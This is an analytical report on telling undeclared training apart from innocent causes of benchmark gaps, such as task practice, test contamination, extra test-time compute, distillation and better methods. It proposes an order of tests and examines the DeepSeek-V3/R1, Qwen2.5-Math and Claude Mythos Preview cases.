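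Some large errors are harmless as long as every model takes the same test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from general capability scores with records of AI use inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times longer than the tasks models complete at OpenAI (after some adjustments by Naam) and 41 times longer than those at Google. Both companies' tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. If the tests overstated every model's practical ability by the same factor, comparisons between models would still be fair. The factor would matter if an outsider compared one developer's internal figure with other models' benchmark results, because that developer's model would look far weaker than it was.

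The outsider should fix the benchmarks, harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts and treatment of cheating before testing the suspect model. If the outsider instead tried ten combinations with independent errors, an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate would go off at least once about 40% of the time, even if the developer had declared the training honestly.

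## Other explanations for a gap, and how to test them

Suppose a model scores 24 points higher on agent tasks than an outsider predicted, and the gap is too large to be chance. The developer may have hidden some agent training. It may also have trained the model on similar tasks without counting that as agent training, let test questions into the training data, allowed more computation per answer, found a better method, or used a stronger model's outputs. An outsider can often separate these causes by changing the test or the models and checking whether the gap remains.

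### Practice on the kind of task tested

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies what happens when developers use their knowledge of common tests to decide how to train a model. This differs from contamination because the model need not see any test questions. For instance, the developers of Qwen included example instructions and answers in pre-training, those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like questions and answers, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

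They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths). They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices, and fitted this formula:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × w

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is pre-training compute. Scores start to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α sets how fast they rise. The variable w is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

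Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used 600,000 maths problems. For a model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, the maths fine-tuning added only about 0.03% to the training compute. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, mainly because the older models improved much more.

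They repeated the experiment with 36 chat models. They also created a gap deliberately by giving some practice to copies of the older base models, then removed it by giving more practice to both the copies and the originals. These are the differences in points, with the later figures showing only the size of the difference, whichever group was ahead:

| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after equal practice | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after equal practice |
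|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Another experiment suggests that newer models had mostly become better at answering lettered multiple-choice questions, and didn't necessarily know more. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer text the model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they switched MMLU from lettered choices to the other format, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, since they would probably have helped in both formats.

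Given these results, an outsider who predicted scores from declared compute using only reference models from before November 2023 would have found an unexplained gain in a typical newer model, even if its developer had openly described its data. The gain was real and came from a change in how developers trained their models, but the outsider would have been wrong to assume that anyone had hidden that change.

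The experiment's method can also help test where a gap comes from. If every model is given the same practice, a gap that comes from practice on one kind of task should nearly disappear, while a gap that comes from extra pre-training compute should remain. This is because compute still predicted scores after the fine-tuning, and did so better than before. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after 64,000 examples. Equal practice could therefore reduce the differences between developers' recipes, which are the largest source of error in a prediction from compute.

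But the practice has to match the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the same fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on GPQA and MuSR, but on MMLU-Pro it reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. A gap that remains after fine-tuning may therefore just mean that the outsider chose the wrong practice data.

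Equal practice also changes how skills relate to each other. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. The share of variation explained by a single general component rose from 70% to 86%. Much of the apparent difference in skill may therefore come from differences in practice, which are what someone looking for undeclared agent training hopes to measure. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the 24 benchmarks tested agent skill.

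### Equal practice on agent tasks

A regulator could fine-tune the suspect model and a group of reference models on the same recordings of successful bug fixes, then test them all again. These invented scores show two possible results:

| Models | Before | After the same agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 28% | 50% |
| Suspect, if it already had similar training | 52% | 55% |
| Suspect, if the gap has another cause | 52% | 70% |

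The gap shrinks from 24 points to 5 in the second row because the suspect had little left to learn from the recordings, but it is still 20 points in the third. The tasks have to be hard enough to leave the suspect room to improve.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model that its developer has already trained well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Qwen 2 and four other models got worse when fine-tuned with the study's standard settings, so they had to make smaller adjustments to these models at each training step. A regulator should choose the settings for each model on separate practice tasks, or it may mistake the effect of a badly chosen setting for evidence of earlier training.

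Even a clear result would not separate hidden agent training from innocent practice with code, because a model trained on ordinary records of code changes might also benefit little from the recordings. To help tell them apart, the regulator could change the harness's tools and command format, and add agent tasks that don't involve code. If the gap appears only with one familiar set of tools, the model has probably learned that format. Practice with code is a poor explanation for a gap that also appears in a browser and on a desktop.

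Suitable practice data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

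Wang and Heckel propose reinforcement learning on the test questions, without the answers. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each test question 32 times, and the training program rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. On MATH500, changing the initial question altered the final score by less than 1 point. To check that models weren't just adapting to particular questions, they trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

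This seems to work for mathematical reasoning. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training scored 27 points higher on average than the original, but the difference almost disappeared after this procedure. The gap on MATH500 between one small Llama model and its reasoning-trained version fell from about 49 points to 6.

Most of the earlier scores came from other researchers' papers, so they are not fully comparable with the later ones. The reasoning-trained Llama model's score fell from 50.0% in the original paper to 46.3% after the procedure, and differences in test settings probably explain some of the change. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

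The method is unsuitable for writing code because two correct programs seldom match, and Wang and Heckel leave agent tasks to future work. The method can also reward wrong answers that match. When Wang and Heckel skipped the initial question on a medical test, one model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

A regulator could replace the vote with a program's own tests, but that would be ordinary agent training and would take much more compute. Together AI's run took about 9,200 GPU-hours for one model, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 to fine-tune their whole collection.

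Giving models equal practice also requires access to their weights (their trained parameters) or a service that lets customers fine-tune them, which some commercial providers don't offer. In an earlier version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) say that training on proprietary task data would be difficult to correct for. If a developer had trained its model on a large private collection of agent tasks, that model could still be ahead after all the models were fine-tuned on public ones.

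### Leaked test questions

A model that has memorised answers should do worse when the questions change. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to the near-zero level of uncontaminated models.

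Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, also exposed memorisation. An increase from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters. A leading model can solve many of the problems without having seen them, and may recognise a familiar problem in new words, so if it was contaminated, its score on the new version would probably fall by a few points rather than collapse. The new questions may also happen to be harder, so an outsider should give both versions to the reference models too. If the suspect model falls from 70% to 58% and the reference models fall from 50% to 48%, the excess drop is 10 points.

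Entirely new questions are a stronger test. Scale AI published an early example, GSM1k, in 2024, with questions written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on it than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both. For agent tasks, an outsider could use bugs reported after the model's release. Hidden agent training should help with those bugs too, but memorised fixes should not.

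Annual competitions are another source of new questions. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the capability boundary, used the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school maths competition, to look for contamination across 90 models. They assumed that scores on both AIME 2025 and the older MATH-500 are S-shaped functions of compute. If a score p follows such a curve, then its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The log-odds of the two scores should therefore also have a straight-line relationship:

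log-odds(y) = α + β × log-odds(m) + γ × d

Here y is the AIME 2025 score and m is the MATH-500 score. The variable d is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME questions became public, and 0 for earlier models. MATH-500 is older than all the models, so its questions could have leaked to any of them, but the AIME questions could have leaked only to the later group. A positive γ means the later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. For example, a γ of 0.5 would raise an expected score of 55% to 67%.

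Zhang and colleagues found a positive γ, with a p-value of 0.15. If there were no real shift, chance would produce a γ at least this large about 15% of the time. This is not clear evidence of contamination, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The formula leaves out compute, so an outsider could apply it to models whose compute is secret. But it measures the average shift across a group of models, which is weak evidence about any one of them. A positive γ could also have an innocent cause, since reasoning training was spreading in early 2025 and may have helped more on AIME than on the easier test. Checking for a shift in agent scores after a benchmark's release would have the same weakness, because later models have probably had more agent training too.

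### More computation per answer

An outsider can check whether a gap comes from extra computation during the evaluation by giving every model the same number of attempts and the same limits on tokens and tool calls, then repeating the evaluation at several limits. If the suspect model is ahead only when it produces five times as many tokens as the reference models, the extra computation explains at least part of the gap.

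Testing models at equal token limits can't fully show whether a gap comes from undeclared training, because training affects how well a model uses extra tokens. Suppose the suspect keeps improving up to 50,000 tokens per task, while other models with the same declared training stop improving at 5,000. The suspect's developer may have given it undeclared reasoning or agent training, even if all the models score the same at 5,000 tokens.

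A commercial service might also make several hidden attempts and return only the best. Slow responses would suggest this, but a regulator would have to run the model on its own machines to be sure.

### Undeclared distillation

Distillation can leave a gap that equal practice doesn't remove. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, most reasoning-trained models lost their lead over the original model, but the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead. If a suspect model stays ahead after equal practice, the cause could be a stronger teacher, hidden compute or better methods.

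The teacher's score is a rough upper limit, so a student that beats every plausible teacher on agent tasks must have had some other help. The outsider could also look for unusual mistakes that the suspect model shares with one other model on new questions. Shared mistakes are suggestive at best, because the web contains many models' outputs and a developer can collect them by accident. Account records from the company that sells access to the teacher would be much better evidence.

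A developer that admits to distillation may still have done agent training. Training on a teacher's answers to general questions should raise knowledge and reasoning scores as well as agent scores, so it would explain a generally strong model better than one that is strong only as an agent. If the developer used recordings of the teacher working through tasks with tools, as Yang and colleagues did, the distillation was itself agent training. The regulator should therefore ask for samples of the data as well as the teacher's name.

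### An unpublished improvement in method

A general improvement in training could explain why a model scores higher than expected from its compute on every test, but not why only its agent score is high. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep a better method secret, but a regulator can ask for evidence in confidence, with an auditor who sees the details and reports only the conclusion.

**Small-scale reruns.** Suppose a developer says that a new way of selecting data makes training five times as efficient. The developer trains pairs of models in front of the auditor at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, with one model in each pair using the new method and one not. The six runs take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of a 10^25 FLOP training run. A fivefold gain at all three sizes would explain about 8 points on the GPQA Diamond trend. If a model scored 12 points above its prediction, about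 4 points would remain unexplained.

A steady gain across model sizes matters because some methods save more compute at larger scales, and extrapolating a growing gain to the full model is risky. The auditor should also fine-tune both models in each pair on the same task data before comparing them, because a new way of selecting data might simply select more material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but all three followed similar trends after equal fine-tuning.

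The developer can repeat a training stage without one of its components and measure how far the score falls. Components can interact, so the separate drops in score may not add up to the total gain.

Repeating the declared post-training is probably the most useful test for undeclared agent training. The developer starts from the checkpoint it saved at the end of pre-training, runs only the declared stages, and lets the auditor test the result. If the released model scores 52% on agent tasks and the retrained model scores 51%, the declared training explains the score. If the retrained model scores 30%, the declaration leaves something out. Repeating post-training would usually cost far less than repeating pre-training, but it could still be expensive for a leading model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

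This comparison would miss agent data in pre-training, because the saved checkpoint would already have been trained on it. The auditor should test the checkpoint on questions about agent work, such as those in APTBench, and inspect samples of the pre-training data.

**Training records.** A successful rerun shows that a method works, but not that the developer used it in the released model. Dated records can connect the method to that model. They would include the tokens and chip hours used in each stage, lists of datasets and practice tasks, and the scores of saved checkpoints. If the agent score jumped from 30% to 50% in one week, the auditor could examine that week's data and chip use. A developer could make the records harder to alter unnoticed by giving the regulator digital fingerprints of its files during training. If someone later changed a file, its fingerprint would no longer match.

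### An order for the tests

Cheap tests that don't need the developer's help should come first, partly because a developer that knows what is coming can prepare its model. A sensible order would be:

1. Repeat the original measurement with the same harness, attempts and token limits for every model, and check the scoring program. Schaeffer and colleagues found a fault in a widely used one that gave MATH's own reference solutions about 70% instead of 100%. An outsider who compared a new score with scores from before the correction could find a gap that had nothing to do with training.
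2. Give the suspect and the reference models reworded tasks and entirely new ones. If the gap disappears, contamination is the likely cause.
3. Try other agent tasks, with unfamiliar tools. A gap on only one benchmark suggests narrow practice, while a gap across several kinds of work makes agent training more likely.
4. Ask the developer about practice tasks, teacher models and unpublished methods before showing it the detailed results. It then has less opportunity to fit its explanation to them.
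5. Fine-tune the suspect and the reference models on the same agent tasks, if the regulator can get access. This is much more expensive than testing alone. For Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, fine-tuning took about 25 times as many GPU-hours as running the benchmarks.
6. Have the developer repeat its declared post-training in front of an auditor. If the result falls well short of the released model, the developer has to identify the training that makes up the difference.

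## Cases in which a model seemed better than its declared training

Three well-known cases show how disputes over declared training go in practice. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 seemed too good for the compute their developer declared. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got much better at mathematics from training that contained no useful information. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above its developer's own trend. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these developers made a false declaration.

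### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with an unusually detailed declaration. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. It reported these chip hours:

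| Stage | Chip hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** |

The total comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and trial runs, according to the report. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The R1 paper described the reinforcement learning but gave no compute figure.

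The figures for V3 are consistent with each other. The parameter method gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, which gives 2,664,000 hours for the whole dataset, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumes a peak speed of 1.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for each chip, which implies a utilisation of about 23%, near the bottom of the normal range. Even at 60% utilisation, the declared hours would have allowed only 2.6 times the declared compute.

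We can also check a smaller stage, the extension to longer texts. It used about 126 billion tokens, judging by the batch sizes in the report, and took about five times as many chip hours per token as pre-training. We would expect an increase, because attention takes more computation per token on longer texts.

People doubted the figures because they expected such a model to need far more compute. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that this level of capability was supposed to require clusters of about 16,000 chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.8 million chip hours, 11 times as many as V3.

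DeepSeek tested its base model against two others in the same harness:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.638 | 0.548 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| MATH | 49.0% | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| HumanEval | 54.9% | 53.0% | 65.2% |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 41.5% | 33.2% | 40.0% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which of the other two models V3 is compared with. On the MMLU-Pro curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, V3's score corresponds to about 4 times as much compute as Llama's. Llama also used nearly 12 times as much compute as V3, so V3 appears to be about 47 times as efficient. Alibaba said it trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter model. V3 is only about 5 times as efficient as that model.

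With the error of 0.72 from the earlier budget, an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate triggers when a model appears to have used about 15 times its declared compute. Comparing V3 with Llama would have triggered it, but comparing V3 with Qwen would not. A regulator would compare V3 with more than one model, but the alarm would still have flagged V3 if most of those models were like Llama.

V3 used a twelfth of Llama's compute and predicted text almost as well. Its advantage on MMLU-Pro is much larger, which suggests that its data were especially good for the skills that benchmarks test.

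#### Hidden chips

The best-known version of this suspicion comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware and had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, which it shared with the hedge fund that founded it. They called the $6 million figure misleading because it covers only the chip time for one training run.

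This criticism of the headlines is fair, but DeepSeek had already stated in its report what the figure excluded. A company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for a training run. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined.

The released model also limits how much pre-training compute DeepSeek could have hidden. As Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on. Any hidden pre-training compute would therefore have gone into extra tokens. Ten times the declared compute would mean 148 trillion tokens, compared with about 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek could have repeated its data many times, but the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly.

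#### Ordinary progress

Amodei argues that V3 needed no special explanation. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he would have expected an equally good model to cost 3 to 4 times less to train. He considers V3 worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a training cost 8 times lower than Sonnet's would have been "on trend".

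Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's declared cost is about $45 million, so V3 would be ahead of his trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. He runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on chip exports to China, which would be harder to justify if DeepSeek had made a unique breakthrough. The factor of 2 is also his own judgement.

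Epoch AI, which did not have that interest, reached a similar conclusion. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks, but it lacked several of V3's published design improvements. Given the low utilisation, Epoch AI thought the question was instead why the run had cost so much. This is partly because V3 spreads its experts over many chips, which spend a lot of time exchanging data.

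#### Distillation

DeepSeek declared one kind of distillation, in which it used an internal R1 model to write answers to maths, coding and logic problems, then fine-tuned V3 on a selection of those answers. It was accused of also using OpenAI's models. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that part of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from those models. Amodei took no position on the accusation.

The declared compute figures can't show whether this accusation is true, because training on a rival's answers takes no more chip time than training on other text of the same length.

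#### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek gave the missing compute figures for R1 when *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is about 147,000 chip hours, which at $2 an hour comes to the $294,000 reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek had also run preparatory experiments on a smaller model, using older chips.

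Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had suggested that DeepSeek left out R1's compute because the figure would reveal how many chips it had. The run DeepSeek later disclosed used a quarter as many chips as V3, so if the disclosure is accurate, the figure would have revealed little about how many chips the company had.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's utilisation, this would take about 490,000 chip hours, almost five times as many as DeepSeek disclosed. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, the disclosed chip hours would not have been enough even at 100% utilisation.

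The likely explanation is an error in the estimate. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote in each training step. It used the figures from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and warned that this was the largest source of uncertainty. An outsider who overlooked the warning could have accused DeepSeek of hiding most of its reinforcement learning.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", letting others verify the method (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). But peer review does not include auditing chip records.

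According to a copy of the Scientific American article, DeepSeek's researchers said in documents published with the paper that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. This is a weaker claim than that the data contained no such outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic made further accusations of distillation against DeepSeek in 2026. Account records could show that DeepSeek had queried a rival's model, but they would be relevant to V3 and R1 only if the queries came before those models were trained. Even then, the records would not show how much the answers helped.

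The evidence therefore supports DeepSeek's compute figures fairly well and leaves the question about distillation open. Erben and colleagues' spot checks would target a model like V3, because its declared compute was below the threshold but it performed like models well above it. In V3's case, that large gap probably did not mean that DeepSeek had understated its compute.

### Qwen2.5 and the random rewards

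Alibaba said that it had pre-trained Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 for mathematics, on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical data. Some of the data came from an earlier Qwen model. Alibaba also said that it had filtered out material overlapping with test questions.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave the 7-billion-parameter version further reinforcement learning on maths problems. Besides rewarding correct answers, they tried rewarding answers at random and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution. Neither of the last two rewards favours correct answers, so one would expect scores to stay the same or fall.

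Instead, its score on MATH-500 rose almost as much as with correct rewards:

| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 points |

The same useless rewards often did not improve Meta's Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The difference must therefore have come largely from what Qwen had learned before the experiment.

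Shao and colleagues looked for a habit the training might have strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before the extra training and in over 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were useless. Answers that used code were also more often correct. The researchers inferred that Qwen had learned to reason this way in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning mostly made it do so more often.

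Random rewards could have this effect because the training algorithm clips each update, which limits how much the probability of a token can change in one step. Shao and colleagues found that clipping tends to favour whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a consistent improvement.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a less favorable explanation, that Qwen had memorized test questions. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced none of the questions from a benchmark released after Qwen2.5. This is strong evidence that many MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data, despite any filter Alibaba had used.

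They then created new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards improved Qwen's scores consistently, while random and wrong rewards did not. On this account, random and wrong rewards had earlier helped the model recall solutions it had already seen.

The two explanations are compatible, because a model can memorise many test questions and also learn to reason in code. The experiments do not show how much each contributed to the 21-point gain. Contamination has better direct evidence, because it explains both the completed questions and the failure on new problems. But contamination does not show that Alibaba deliberately trained on the test, because copies of the MATH questions are common on the web.

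The researchers learned about Qwen's earlier training by giving several open models the same treatment and comparing how they responded, much as the equal-practice experiments did. They didn't use a scaling law or a compute figure, and anyone with the model's weights could repeat the experiments.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners, mainly to help them find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes training on a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". This description does not give a parameter count, token count or compute figure, or list the post-training stages.

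Nobody outside the company could therefore calculate an expected score from the declaration. Anthropic compared the model with its own past progress instead.

#### The slope ratio

Anthropic made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plotted its own best models against time, keeping only those that had set a new record, and fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is

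slope ratio = (points gained per year after the break) / (points gained per year before the break)

A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and a ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

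The measure is unstable because so few models come after the break. Suppose the scores of a company's models normally rise 15 points a year, and its next model comes out two months after the last and scores 8 points higher. That is a rate of 48 points a year, a ratio of 3.2 to the normal rate. If the company had released the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24 points a year and the ratio 1.6.

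The scores are also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure how far ahead it was. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, and the model's error bars remained wide. Removing certain benchmarks or models changed the size of the bend but not its direction.

To check whether a newly released model always looks like a break in the trend, Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release.

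#### How far above the trend

The distance from the earlier trend is easier to interpret than the ratio. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal error.

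An outside measurement also showed a jump, though only in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

The 7-month lead mostly concerns exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find new flaws. Companies reported far more flaws after gaining access to the model, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them.

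Some of the public disagreement came from testing different versions. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 on the cybersecurity index, while the version released in April was much stronger. Anyone checking a declaration would have to make sure it described the version they tested.

#### What caused it

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models then available. Anthropic describes this as its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

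The card's other arguments concern whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, not what made this model better. For instance, staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because research also needs compute. The company had a stake in the answer because a doubling of progress due to AI is a threshold in its safety policy.

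METR's later investigation of Anthropic only partly agrees with this account. METR estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, but it attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Both conclusions could be right, because METR studied a longer period and Anthropic was explaining one model. Still, the two investigations emphasised different causes even though both had inside access, and an outsider with only the scores cannot choose between them.

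Opus 4.7's return to the trend suggests that something specific to Mythos Preview produced the jump, such as a larger size or a technique that Anthropic had not yet used elsewhere. It would also be consistent with a general advance that came too late to be used in Opus 4.7.

Nothing here suggests concealment. Anthropic itself reported the jump in the same document as its short description of the training, and that description is so vague that almost any result would be consistent with it.

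### How much the gaps revealed

Of the three gaps, the smaller ones were no easier to explain. V3 looked up to 47 times as efficient as a well-known competitor, yet outsiders could narrow down the causes because DeepSeek had published its figures, its methods and the model. Mythos Preview's gap was much smaller, at about five months ahead of trend, but outsiders still have to trust people who have seen inside Anthropic about its cause.

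The cases also show that a developer's silence is poor evidence of guilt. DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training compute when it released the model in January 2025, which led to a theory about secret chips. The figure was unremarkable when a journal published it eight months later, and a regulator could have asked for it in January.

None of the three cases is a confirmed example of undeclared training that a regulator could use to calibrate the method. To learn how often the method catches a false declaration, researchers would have to train models, leave some training stages out of the declarations, and give the models to testers who see only the declared stages.
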